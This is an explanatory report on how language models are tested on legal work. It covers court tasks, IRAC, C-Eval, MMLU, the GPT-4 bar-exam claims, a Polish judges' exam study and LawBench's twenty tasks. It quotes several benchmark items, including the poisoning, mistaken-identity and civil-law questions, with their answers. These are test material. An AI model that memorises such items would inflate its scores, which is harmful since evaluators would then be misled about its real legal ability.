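# Testing language models on legal work: general exam suites, LawBench and LegalBench

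## Court work, legal reasoning and how a benchmark scores a model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to requests. Lawyers and judges use these models to look up law, summarize long documents and, in some courts, draft judgments. Researchers measure how well the models do this work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks are exam suites, which collect school, university and professional exam questions and treat law as one subject among dozens. Others contain only legal tasks. Two prominent ones are LawBench, which Chinese researchers built from Chinese legal data, and LegalBench, which lawyers and computer scientists built mostly from American material.

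Whether a high score on any of these benchmarks means a model is fit for legal practice depends on what that practice involves. Court work is a good place to start because it follows a fairly fixed order and ends in a written document.

### A case from filing to judgment

Suppose a tile falls from the front of an apartment block and smashes the roof of a parked car, and the car's owner sues the company that manages the building. This is a civil case, a dispute in which one party wants money or some other remedy from another. The judge first reads the file, which contains the owner's complaint, the company's reply, the management contract, photographs, a repair bill and perhaps three years of inspection records. The judge then identifies the points in dispute. The company admits that the tile came off the building, so nobody has to prove that. It denies that it neglected the façade and argues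 that the repair bill is too high. The rest of the file matters only where it helps settle those two points.

The judge or a clerk then looks for the relevant law, which may include a statute on damage from buildings and earlier decisions about how often a careful manager inspects a façade. The facts have to come from evidence, such as an inspection log with a fourteen-month gap or a roofer's testimony that the tile had been loose since the winter. The judge applies the law to these facts, decides whether the company took reasonable care and how much it owes, and writes down the reasons. The losing side will look for grounds of appeal in those reasons, and later courts may use them as guidance. Each of these steps in deciding a case is a judicial task. Judges move back and forth between them, since an earlier decision can point to a factual question that neither party had raised.

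A criminal case involves the same tasks, with the state as the accuser. Suppose a warehouse worker is accused of taking forty phones. The file holds an indictment, camera footage, stock lists and police interviews, and the dispute may be over whether he is the man in the footage. The prosecutor has to meet a stricter standard of proof than the car owner did. Finding the law includes choosing the offence. In many countries, taking the phones is theft if they were never in the worker's charge and embezzlement if his employer had entrusted them to him. If the court convicts him, it must also set a sentence within the limits of the statute, weighing factors such as the value of the phones, his record and whether he gave them back. Where a jury sits, the jurors find the facts and usually return a verdict without reasons.

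*Governing adjudication with AI* (Oh and Sungsoo Choi, 2026) proposes that Korean researchers who train programs to predict criminal judgments treat guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence as three separate stages. On this view, the choice of what to predict already has legal consequences. Predicting only the length of a prison term, for example, presupposes a conviction.

### Which tasks courts hand to AI

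In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues wrote to a random sample of 502 US federal judges, drawn from 1,738, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). The most common use of AI was legal research. 30.0% of the responding judges used AI for it themselves, and 39.8% reported that others in their chambers did. Document review came next at 15.5%, and 4.5% let AI inform their decisions. Only two of the 110 judges who answered (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions or other filed documents, and two (1.8%) used it to make decisions.

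The share of judges who report using no AI depends on how the question is worded. When shown a list of twelve products, 38.4% said they had never used any of them at work. When the next question asked what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the products, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues attribute this to oversight, very light use, or both. They also warn that judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to reply. The ranking of the tasks is probably more reliable than any single percentage. One reply suggests why judges hold back from using AI more. A law clerk who had finished a memo asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist.

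Even judges who adopted generative AI early set much the same limit on its use. The National Center for State Courts, an American organisation that supports court administration, describes interviews with thirteen such judges in *Judicial use of generative AI*. All thirteen insisted that judges must remain "the deciders".

In 2025 Korea's judiciary published a plan listing what it wants an AI system to do for its courts. The system is to be ready by 2028, at a cost of 16 billion won. According to Asia Business Daily's *Summary of Case Issues*, its functions include searching statutes and precedents, outlining a new complaint or indictment and the punishment provisions that may apply, organising the issues, transcribing speech and proofreading judgments. It would also estimate, before the first hearing, whether a civil or family case is likely to settle. The Supreme Court of Korea opened a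 pilot in February 2026. Choi (2026), in *AI to Assist Judges*, reports that the pilot system finds and summarises legal materials and displays the underlying precedents or statutes beside each answer so that users can check them. According to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*, the next phase will add summaries of the parties' filings, and checks of draft rulings for logical errors will come later.

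So far this is close to the American pattern. But Oh points out that the Korean court's separate Judicial AI Roadmap of December 2025 also names improvements to the sentencing system and the assessment of recidivism risk, the chance that an offender will reoffend. Those tasks are much closer to the decision itself. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark whose four tasks come from the American survey and the 2025 plan, treats the difference between assisting a judge and replacing one as something to test in its own right.

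Some Chinese courts have gone further with drafting. The South China Morning Post reports that Shenzhen's intermediate court built a system in 2024 that now covers 85 procedures, from filing and review to hearings and document preparation. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) studied how judges there work with it. The judge first reaches a decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. In Kunshan, near Shanghai, a judge had a case similar to the one about the tile, on whether a property management company had met its duty of safety protection. An AI system sorted and summarised the file and flagged the legal questions, and after the hearing the judge used AI to generate more than 70% of the draft judgment. This account comes from CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, and describes a single showcase case, so it is weak evidence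 of ordinary practice. Brazil permits similarly broad use. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, reports that a manual from the judges' school of Rio de Janeiro allows AI at practically every stage of preparing a decision. Judges there can choose whether to mention AI in the ruling, but the court's internal systems must log its use.

In the Shenzhen sequence, judges decide the outcome and then have the model argue for it. A benchmark that has a model predict the outcome from the facts measures a different skill.

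### Civil law and common law

Tests of legal work also differ because legal systems do. Most countries belong roughly to one of two families. The first is called civil law, a phrase lawyers also use for disputes between private parties. France, Germany, Brazil, Japan and Korea are civil law countries, and China's system largely follows the same model. Their legislatures set out the main rules in codes, which are long statutes in numbered articles, and judges are expected to base their judgments on an article. Earlier decisions guide judges but generally do not formally bind them. The reason is constitutional, since making law is the legislature's job. The French Civil Code of 1804 expressly forbade judges to lay down general rules when deciding cases.

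England, the United States, Australia and India have common law systems. English judges worked out much of the law of contract, property and injury case by case, long before Parliament legislated on these subjects. In large areas of law, earlier decisions were the only text to apply, so they became the source of the rules. A lower court must follow what a higher court in the same system has held on a point of law. Such a binding decision is called a precedent, though lawyers also use the word loosely for any helpful earlier case.

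The contrast is one of degree. American tax and bankruptcy law consists of enormous statutes. French courts built most of the country's accident law on five short articles of the 1804 code, and nobody could learn that law from the articles alone. Since 2010, China's Supreme People's Court has had a system of guiding cases, which lower courts are supposed to consult in similar disputes. Finding earlier decisions is therefore part of a judge's work nearly everywhere.

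The difference affects what a benchmark can count as a correct answer. The answer to a Chinese test item can be the number of an article in a national code. *LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the United States a rule may come from the Constitution, a federal or state statute, a regulation or a court opinion, and that the rule in California may differ from the rule in New York. An American item often has to name the jurisdiction to have a single answer.

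### IRAC and the legal syllogism

American law students learn to set out an argument in four steps: Issue, Rule, Application and Conclusion (IRAC). Guha and colleagues use these steps to sort the tasks in LegalBench, and illustrate them with an invented company, BusinessMart, which Amy sues in a federal court. Federal courts can hear certain disputes between citizens of different states, and for this purpose a company is a citizen of the state where it has its "principal place of business", among other places. BusinessMart makes most of its sales in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

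The issue is where the company's principal place of business lies. The rule comes from *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, in which the US Supreme Court held that it is the place from which a corporation's senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. Application means picking out the facts that matter under this rule. The chief executive and the board work at the headquarters in California, and they are the kind of officers the Court had in mind, while the Texan sales and the Floridian factory drop out. The conclusion is California. (The example also bears out the point about degree, for the phrase stands in a statute and its meaning comes from a precedent.)

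The legal syllogism is an older and barer description of the same reasoning, and the usual one in civil law countries. It has a general rule, a statement of the facts and a conclusion that follows from the two:

- A company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct it.
- BusinessMart's senior officers direct it from California.
- BusinessMart's principal place of business is California.

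The third line follows from the first two, so the difficulty of legal work lies in establishing those two. Someone has to identify the question, find *Hertz* rather than a superseded case, and notice which facts count. IRAC has separate steps for finding the issue and the rule, which the syllogism assumes have already been done. Even the second line can be a matter of judgment. If BusinessMart's chief executive had worked from home in Oregon and its board had met by video, two competent lawyers could know the rule and still disagree about the answer. A benchmark can supply any part of this chain and leave the model to produce the rest, so a model that answers "California" when given *Hertz* has done much less than one that had to find the case.

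### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is made up of items, such as the facts about BusinessMart and the question of where it has its principal place of business. Each item normally has a reference answer, which the makers of the benchmark treat as correct. The researchers put the item into a prompt, the text that the model receives, along with instructions such as "Answer with the name of one state." In few-shot testing the prompt also includes a handful of similar questions with their answers, while in zero-shot testing it includes none. Older legal programs had to be trained on thousands of labelled examples for every task, which was expensive because the labelling took lawyers' time. Guha and colleagues observe that using a few examples in the prompt removes most of that cost, so benchmark builders can spend their effort on more tasks.

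The model replies in free text, and a program must find the answer in it. This step, called answer extraction, is sometimes difficult. If the model writes "The officers run the company from Sacramento, so that is its principal place of business," a program searching for the word "California" finds nothing, and sound reasoning earns no credit. Researchers can mark such a reply wrong or count it separately as having no extractable answer. Either way, a low score may reflect failure to follow the answer format as much as weak legal reasoning.

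A metric then turns the comparison with the reference answer into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of items with the right answer, but it can be very misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose 90 of 100 contract clauses do not limit the seller's liability and 10 do. A model that answers "no" every time scores 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class of answer. Here that is 100% on the clauses without a limit and 0% on the others, so the model scores 50%, no better than flipping a coin. When a model predicts a prison term, a sensible metric gives more credit for a closer prediction. If the court imposed 36 months, a prediction of 34 should score higher than a prediction of 6. A summary or an opinion has no single right text, so researchers either measure how many words it shares with a reference text, which is easy but crude, or have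 a person or another model mark it against a list of points.

Finally, the benchmark averages the results, which can hide large differences between tasks. A model might score 90% on a task with 1,000 items and 40% on a task with 50. The macro-average, which counts every task equally, is 65%, while pooling all the items gives nearly 88%. Both figures are correct, but a court that wanted help with the second task couldn't tell from either how well the model does on it.

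Contamination, saturation and construct validity also matter when reading a published score. Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer that it seems to have worked out. This is a constant worry in law because past exam papers and court decisions are public. Saturation means that the leading models score so close together that a benchmark no longer separates them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test can be free of contamination and hard enough to separate the best models, and still have poor construct validity. Guha and colleagues raise this kind of doubt about professional exams such as the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers. They think it does not always represent how lawyers would actually use a model.

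## General exam suites and what their law questions leave out

The doubt about bar exams applies more strongly to general exam suites, where law is only a small part of the test. C-Eval, a prominent Chinese suite, is a useful example because its developers explained their choices and published scores for each subject.

### How C-Eval works

C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Huang, Bai and colleagues, in *C-EVAL* (2023), divide the questions into four levels: middle school (1,409), high school (1,594), college (6,249) and professional qualifications (4,696). They chose 25 college subjects to cover all 13 official categories of undergraduate degree, and took 12 professional subjects from the state's directory of vocational qualifications. The subjects range from middle-school physics to veterinary medicine and tour guiding. Translating an American suite, though easier,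 would have left out things that Chinese users care about, including Chinese law.

Most of the questions come from mock exams that are publicly available online. Some of the college questions come from past papers at leading universities, shared by students, and about 2,000 are practice questions for the graduate entrance exam from a website that charges for access. Huang and colleagues avoided the official national exams because those questions circulate so widely that they have probably appeared in models' training data. For the same reason, they preferred PDF and Word files to plain web pages and keep most of the answers secret. Five questions per subject serve as worked examples, another 1,346 have public answers so that developers can check their progress, and the remaining 12,342 form the test. Developers upload their model's answers to the C-Eval website to get a score.

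Every question has four options and one right answer. The researchers randomly removed wrong options from questions that had more than four, and discarded questions that had fewer. A short program extracts the chosen letter from the model's reply. The score in each subject is the share of questions answered correctly, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the 52 subject scores.

Blind guessing scores 25% on average. Always answering C, the most common correct letter, would score only 26.4%, and always answering A would score 22.9%. Guessing therefore makes low scores look better than they are. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average, so a score of 56% corresponds to knowing about 41% of the answers. This is only a rough guide, because a model that doesn't know the answer can often rule out an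 option or two.

### The law questions

Two of the 52 subjects are entirely about law. "Law" is a college subject with 250 questions, and "Legal Professional", with 243, follows the qualification exam that Chinese judges, prosecutors and lawyers must pass. A third subject, a compulsory university course in ideology and morals, also includes some basic law. The two law subjects make up 3.5% of the questions and, because each subject counts equally, just under 4% of the overall score. A model that went from random guessing to perfect marks in both would gain less than three points overall.

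Of the 11 models that Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-4 had the best overall score, at 66.4% without worked examples. It scored about ten points lower on legal subjects, with 56.1% in Law and 55.3% in Legal Professional. ChatGPT, second overall with 51.0%, scored 42.1% and 40.5% in the same subjects.

The law scores also fell when models reasoned step by step before answering. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 dropped from 60.6% to 54.8% in Law and from 54.4% to 48.4% in Legal Professional, and ChatGPT dropped by 9 and 12 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that many C-Eval subjects need little reasoning, so that the extra steps only add chances for error. Each law subject has only about 220 test questions, so a six-point drop could be partly luck, but all four scores fell. This is an odd result for a test of law, since written reasons are the main thing a judge produces. Perhaps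 the questions mostly test recall, or perhaps the models of 2023 reasoned badly about law, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Chinese suites use much the same kind of question. *M3KE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) prints a criminal-law item from its suite of 20,477 four-option questions in 71 subjects. In the item, A wants to kill B and puts poison in B's food. After B has eaten it, A regrets the act, explains everything and takes B to hospital, where the doctors find that the "poison" was not toxic and B is unharmed. The candidate must say whether A's conduct is no crime, an attempt, a discontinued crime or a completed crime.

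A completed crime is easy to rule out, since B is alive. The choice between the two middle options depends on why the crime failed. Under China's Criminal Law, an offender who fails for reasons independent of his will has committed an attempt, while one who voluntarily gives up or effectively prevents the result has discontinued the crime. A court may reduce the punishment for an attempt but must waive it for a discontinued crime that did no damage. B survived because the powder was harmless, a reason independent of A's will, which points to an attempt. But A turned back while he still believed that B was dying, and the leniency for discontinued crimes is meant to encourage offenders to do that. A defence lawyer could also argue that A committed no crime because the powder could not kill anyone, but the candidate can choose only one option.

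MMLU, the American suite whose multiple-choice format C-Eval follows, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Three of the subjects are legal: professional law, with 1,534 test questions, international law, with 121, and jurisprudence, with 108. Together they supply about an eighth of the test questions, but only 5% of the score if every subject counts equally. One criminal-law question in the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, resembles the poisoning item. Davis sets out to kill Adams, mistakes Brooks for him and shoots, but misses Brooks and wounds Case, whom he had not seen. The question is whom Davis attempted to kill. The right answer is "Brooks only", because Davis fired at the man in front of him and his mistake about that man's identity makes no difference.

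Law has a much larger share of MMCU, the suite that Zeng presented in *Measuring Massive Multitask Chinese Understanding* (2023). It makes up 3,695 of 11,900 questions. One of them gives four situations and asks which of them civil law governs:

- a taxpayer wants a refund of overpaid income tax
- the owner of a lost phone promises a reward to whoever returns it
- a man promises his girlfriend in writing that they will travel to Europe if he finds a job in Shanghai
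- a young volunteer regularly helps out at a welfare home

The correct answer is the reward. The tax claim falls under administrative law, and the other two create no legal obligation. The question neatly tests a basic distinction, though a practising lawyer would rarely need to think about it.

The format is still used for more specialised work. *LEGO* (2026) describes a system that answers four-option questions on Chinese civil law with articles of the Civil Code in the prompt, and one of the twenty tasks in *LawBench* (2023) is of the same type. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) reports a search of two decades of exams for labour-law questions, which kept only the 177 with a single correct option. China's qualification exam also has questions with several correct options and a written paper on cases, so a benchmark that keeps only single-answer questions leaves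 out much of what makes the exam hard.

### The same case in a courtroom

The exam item gives as facts that A wanted to kill B and that he later regretted poisoning B's food. At a trial, the prosecutor would have to prove the intent, perhaps from messages, from the purchase of the powder or from what A told the doctors, and A's lawyer might reply that he only meant to make B ill. The moment of regret would need proof too. If A spoke up only after B had complained of the taste and reached for the phone, his change of heart would look less voluntary. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal consultations, tests roughly the opposite skill. A simulated layperson describes a civil dispute, and the model should ask for any essential fact that is missing instead of predicting the outcome.

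The options also reveal the issue, which is how far the crime got. A judge reading the file would have to notice this and also decide which offence was at stake. In IRAC terms, the item supplies the issue and marks only the conclusion, so the score doesn't show whether the model identified the rule and applied it. And because the right answer is always among the options, a model may recognise an answer it would never have produced on its own.

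The questions also don't require a model to find or cite the law. The judge would need the articles on attempt and discontinuance, and probably earlier decisions on harmless poisons. A model that picks the right letter earns the mark even if it would have cited an article that doesn't exist. The American law clerk whose AI-written memo relied on ten invented cases would not have learned of that danger from a multiple-choice score.

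The other large omission is the reasons for a legal conclusion, which the losing side and later courts both rely on. A benchmark can require them. The instructions in *PLawBench* (2026), for instance, require a conclusion, the relevant facts, the reasoning that connects them to the law, and the text of the statute.

In *LexEval*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that C-Eval mainly uses high-school and university questions, and that general suites fail to capture tasks such as summarising cases, finding similar ones and predicting judgments. This is a little unfair to C-Eval, since a third of its questions are professional. Their own benchmark covers all three of those tasks, but they turned everything except text generation into multiple-choice questions because accuracy is a clear and simple metric. As a result, 19 of its 23 tasks, including predicting a criminal's penalty,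 only require the model to choose an option.

### Leaked questions and rising scores

C-Eval's precautions against leaks did not work very well. In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) searched the web for each of the 1,346 questions with public answers, together with its correct answer. They checked whether the resulting pages were in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive contained 45.8% of the questions, and for 40.6% of the 1,346 it contained the answer too. For MMLU's test questions, the figures were 29.1% and 24.3%. Avoiding the official exams was evidently not enough, because teachers and students also share mock exams.

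A model may not have memorised a question just because it appears in Common Crawl, so Li, Guerin and Lin compared scores on leaked and clean questions. Some models did up to 14% better on the leaked questions in C-Eval, but there was very little difference on MMLU. The C-Eval gap could also arise because easier questions spread more widely. The search did not cover C-Eval's private test answers, but Huang and colleagues split the questions at random, so a similar share of the test questions has probably leaked. Keeping the answer key private does little good if a tutoring site also publishes the question and its answer.

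Scores on C-Eval have risen steeply since. GPT-4 scored highest in the original test by Huang and colleagues, with 66.4%, or 68.7% when the prompt included five examples. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported 91.8% for its model R1, and models have improved greatly since. At that level C-Eval is close to saturation, and some of the remaining errors probably come from faulty questions. EvalScope, a software toolkit for running benchmarks, still describes C-Eval as a standard test for Chinese models.

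This average barely reflects how well a model does in law. R1's overall score would have been only about two-thirds of a point lower if it had scored 75% in both law subjects than if it had scored 91.8%. To show that its model knows Chinese law, a laboratory would have to publish the two subject scores separately, and even then each would rest on a couple of hundred questions.

### The bar-exam claims of 2023

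The most famous exam result in law, GPT-4's bar exam score, came from outside the general suites. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam has multiple-choice questions, essays and a performance test, in which candidates do a practical task such as writing a memo or a client letter. Katz and colleagues reported in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that GPT-4 beat the average human candidate on the multiple-choice part. The written parts were harder to assess because they needed human markers.

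In 2024 Eric Martínez re-examined the claim. The top-10% figure came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July and who score lower than candidates in general. Martínez estimated that the same answers put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

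Leaked questions do not seem to explain the original result; the dispute was about what the score meant. According to Li, Guerin and Lin, the bar exam was one of only four of the 34 exams in OpenAI's report for which the company found no contamination.

A Brazilian experiment from the same period showed a similar gap between choosing answers and writing them. The Brazilian bar exam begins with 80 multiple-choice questions. Those who pass then draft a procedural document and answer open questions in a field of law they have chosen. Models passed the first stage, but lawyers found their written work incomplete, incoherent or procedurally wrong. GPT-4 and its contemporaries are several generations old, so none of these results describes what a current model can do. However, the same gap appeared two years later in newer models tested under stricter conditions.

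### Three models sit a Polish judges' exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, for example when a company thinks a city wrongly rejected its bid. In 2025 it was recruiting up to 13 new members. Applicants needed a law degree, a professional legal qualification and at least five years' experience in the field. They then had to take a 50-question test, write a judgment on a set case in two hours, and attend an interview.

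Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on the first two parts of the exam. The models took it after the human applicants had finished, under the same time limits, and the researchers had not seen the questions. Unlike the humans, each model had a search system that retrieved passages from statutes, commentary and earlier decisions. The chamber's examiners marked the work.

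On the knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, mostly because request limits let it answer only 30 of the 50 questions within the hour. It got 20 of those right. The study's conclusion puts all three models between 70 and 74 points, which contradicts its own results. Most questions had three options, so guessing would have gotten about a third of the marks.

These scores disappointed both the researchers and the examiners. On questions from earlier years, the search system had raised GPT-4.1's score from 77.9% to 88.4%. The examiners had expected more than 90%, and thought that a person with all the legislation to hand would have got everything right. When the researchers later tried a simpler search that also used the answer options as search terms, GPT-4.1 scored 84% on the 2025 questions and Claude scored only 54%. They point out that the 84% is a poor guide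 to practice, since a judge with a legal question has no list of possible answers to search with.

The written case concerned a company that had lost a contract because one of its documents was incomplete. According to the answer key, Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law required the public buyer to ask the company to complete the document. The chamber should therefore uphold the appeal, order the buyer to judge the bids again, and make it pay costs of 18,760 zloty. A good judgment also had to deal with several formal points, such as the ten-day period for appealing, which would have ended on a Saturday and so ran until the following Monday.

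The examiners gave up to 90 points for substance and up to 10 for language. A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. No model met either condition. The last column of the table shows the marks GPT-4o gave when the researchers had it grade the same texts.

| Model | Knowledge test (%) | Examiners: substance (of 90) | Examiners: language (of 10) | Examiners: total (of 100) | GPT-4o: total (of 100) |
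|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 30 | 7 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40 | 23 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 70 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 85 |

All three models scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. GPT-4.1 set out its ruling correctly but discussed a legal problem that the case did not raise and cited irrelevant decisions in support. Claude cited articles that don't exist, miscalculated deadlines and divided the costs wrongly. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal and ruled on claims that nobody had made. The models also got the number of judges on the panel wrong, although Karp and colleagues are inconsistent about which number was right.

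The examiners found Claude's ruling largely correct, so it would probably have earned full marks on a multiple-choice question asking whether to uphold or dismiss the appeal. But the text failed badly as a judgment because its reasons did not support the ruling. GPT-4.1's text, by contrast, read so much like a professional document that it fooled the examiners at first. One of them remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

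The models could find the facts in a case file well enough. In a separate trial on 101 of the chamber's real cases, GPT-4.1 was right on 98.6% of yes-or-no points, such as whether the buyer had received a copy of the appeal, and on 98.1% of dates, fees and other details. The models had more trouble deciding which provision governed those facts, and why.

Karp and colleagues acknowledge that the search system was partly to blame. It looked for similar wording, so it sometimes fetched provisions from unrelated statutes that used the same terms. The team had also worked closely with only one practising lawyer. The examiners knew they were marking a machine's work, because the exam rules did not allow a blind test. They insisted that this had not influenced them, since the texts were so much worse than those of human candidates, but people are poor judges of their own bias, and the study gives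 no marks for human candidates for comparison. A newer model with a better search system might well pass. Even so, unlike exam suites, the study gives both a multiple-choice score and an expert's mark for the same model in the same field of law. Bielik finished four points behind GPT-4.1 on the test and 29 points behind it on the judgment.

### The model grader's marks

GPT-4o graded the three judgments with an answer key, a marking scheme with eight criteria, and instructions to read with the critical eye of a senior judge. Its scores would have been easy passes for all three. Only five points separated its highest score from its lowest, compared with 29 points for the examiners. It ranked Claude first, while the examiners ranked GPT-4.1 first. Its scores for language were close to the examiners' scores, at least for the larger models. For the use of legal provisions, GPT-4o gave each judgment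 28 points out of 30, and the examiners gave each one zero.

GPT-4o's comments on Bielik's judgment suggest how this happened. They pointed out that the judgment relied on Article 107(3), which restricts the completion of documents, when it should have considered Article 107(2). The whole case depended on that point, but GPT-4o called the error a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points.

A test of three texts and one grader, which is now an old model, cannot show that model graders fail in general. Still, the two sets of totals differ by 51 to 77 points, far more than two strict but reasonable examiners might disagree by. Anyone who replaces multiple-choice questions with written answers and has a model mark them should first compare its marks with those of lawyers.

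### What exam questions are good for

The best argument for exam questions is that they are also easy to mark consistently. Huang and colleagues could run most models through the whole of C-Eval within a day and mark the answers with a few lines of code. Two laboratories that feed the same answers into the program get the same score. In Poland, a panel of experienced judges had to read long documents closely to produce three marks, and another panel might have given different ones. New multiple-choice questions are also fairly cheap to write. Li, Ai and colleagues paid legal experts 70 cents for each approved question, or $4,375 for 6,250 questions.

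Exams also come with human scores. On *JEC-QA*, a 2020 collection of questions from China's former judicial exam, people with legal skills scored 81%, people without them scored 64%, and the best programs of the time scored about 28%. A benchmark built from tasks that nobody sets for people has no human scores unless its makers collect them.

However, an employer can learn more from a person's exam pass than from a model's. A person who has learned enough law to answer the questions has usually spent years reading cases and writing about them, and the Polish chamber also asked for five years' experience. A model can acquire the knowledge without the other abilities that people develop along with it. A person who scored 70% on the test, as Bielik did, would seem a weak but serious candidate, and would not make the mistake of dating a judgment before the appeal it decides.

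Low scores are therefore easier to interpret than high ones. A model that gets 40% on questions about basic Chinese law probably shouldn't advise anyone on Chinese law without a good source to consult, and an inexpensive test that reveals this is useful. Magis-Bench and LEXam both use law exam questions that call for written answers instead of multiple choice.

A last defence of the exams is that their scores may correlate with performance on legal work, in which case they could stand in for more expensive tests. Huang and colleagues' figures allow a small check of the first step, from general ability to legal knowledge. Four models tested without worked examples averaged 66.4%, 51.0%, 44.0% and 40.6% across all subjects, and scored 56.1%, 42.1%, 37.6% and 34.8% in Law. The models rank in the same order on both measures, and the correlation is above 0.99.

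The agreement between the two sets of scores proves little, because both come from the same suite and use the same question format. The four models also differed so widely in general ability that almost any two sensible tests would rank them alike, just as a spelling test and an arithmetic test would both place ten-year-olds above six-year-olds. A court or law firm choosing between two leading models is comparing systems much closer in ability, and both may score above 90% on C-Eval. The Polish study is more relevant because it compares an exam score with legal work that experts marked, but three models are too few for a meaningful correlation, and one of them ran out of time. A useful study would have lawyers mark written work from many models with similar exam scores, without knowing which model produced each piece.

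## LawBench: twenty tasks from Chinese legal data

LawBench tests models on twenty tasks, most of which start from court records, statutes or questions people have asked lawyers. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023), a team based mainly in Nanjing and Shanghai, released the benchmark in September 2023 and ran 51 models on it. The version they published a year later, *LawBench*, gives results for 21 models, including several newer ones.

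### Why exams and foreign tests fell short

Like Guha and colleagues, Fei and colleagues doubted that bar exams reflect how people use language models. They cited earlier research in which ChatGPT passed such exams but struggled with realistic legal tasks. LawBench includes some exam questions and adds tasks that require a model to extract facts from a judgment, correct a legal document or advise a member of the public.

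The team objected to foreign benchmarks because Chinese judges have to base decisions on statutes, so a model that handles American precedents well may do badly in China. *LawBench* overstates this by assigning all the earlier foreign benchmarks to common law countries. One of them tests Korean law and another Swiss law, and both countries have civil law systems. The conclusion still holds, because a model can't learn from the Swiss codes which article of China's Criminal Law covers credit card fraud. The team also found no foreign benchmark that tested proofreading documents or identifying the "dispute focus", the point on which the parties disagree, though Chinese courts attach great importance to both.

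### Three of Bloom's six levels

LawBench sorts its tasks by Bloom's taxonomy, whereas most benchmarks of the time sorted theirs by subject or difficulty. The taxonomy, which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his collaborators first proposed in 1956, is used by teachers to plan courses. It ranks learning goals in six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. The LawBench team kept only the first three because it found the boundaries between the higher levels too hard to draw. The difficulty is real in legal work, where a judge deciding whether a company inspected its façade often enough applies a rule, analyses a log and evaluates a roofer's testimony all at once. But the cut also removed "create", the level where writing a judgment most obviously belongs.

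The results don't support the team's argument that a model that remembers the law poorly should also do poorly at choosing the right article for a set of facts. The team had hoped that the levels would help with diagnosis in this way. Wisdom-Interrogatory, a legal model trained on a large number of statutes, was the best at reciting articles, with 43.05 points, but scored only 32.84 at choosing them. InternLM2-20B, a general Chinese model, scored 11.95 at reciting and 69.98 at choosing. Reciting means producing an article's exact wording from its number, while choosing means going from facts to a number, and a good judge may well be able to choose the right article without being able to recite it.

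Fei and colleagues gave three reasons for testing a model's memory of statutes even when it can look them up: search systems do not reliably find the right provision, a model needs some basic concepts to understand what they find, and answering from memory is faster.

### The twenty tasks

Eleven of the tasks come from two series of programming competitions, the Challenge of AI in Law (CAIL) and the Legal AI Challenge (LAIC). Two use judicial exam questions from JEC-QA. The rest come from a national database of laws, a research dataset of events in judgments (LEVEN), a consultation website (Hualv) and material that developers shared online. The team itself collected the data for article recitation and consultation, and sampled the data for the other tasks from existing datasets.

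| No. | Task | Source | Answer | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Article recitation | National law database | Free text | ROUGE-L |
| 1-2 | Knowledge questions | JEC-QA | One option | Accuracy |
| 2-1 | Document proofreading | CAIL 2022 | Free text | F0.5 |
| 2-2 | Dispute focus | LAIC 2021 | One label | F1 |
| 2-3 | Marital disputes | AI Studio | Several labels | F1 |
| 2-4 | Topic of an inquiry | CrimeKgAssistant | One label | Accuracy |
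| 2-5 | Reading comprehension | CAIL 2019 | Extracted text | rc-F1 |
| 2-6 | Named entities | CAIL 2022 | Extracted text | soft-F1 |
| 2-7 | News summary | CAIL 2021 | Free text | ROUGE-L |
| 2-8 | Opposing arguments | CAIL 2022 | One option | Accuracy |
| 2-9 | Event detection | LEVEN | Several labels | F1 |
| 2-10 | Trigger words | LEVEN | Extracted text | soft-F1 |
| 3-1 | Articles from facts | CAIL 2018 | Several labels | F1 |
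| 3-2 | Article from a scenario | LawGPT | Free text | ROUGE-L |
| 3-3 | Charge | CAIL 2018 | Several labels | F1 |
| 3-4 | Prison term, without article text | CAIL 2018 | Number | nLog-distance |
| 3-5 | Prison term, with article text | CAIL 2018 | Number | nLog-distance |
| 3-6 | Case analysis | JEC-QA | One option | Accuracy |
| 3-7 | Criminal damages | LAIC 2021 | Number | Accuracy |
| 3-8 | Consultation | Hualv | Free text | ROUGE-L |

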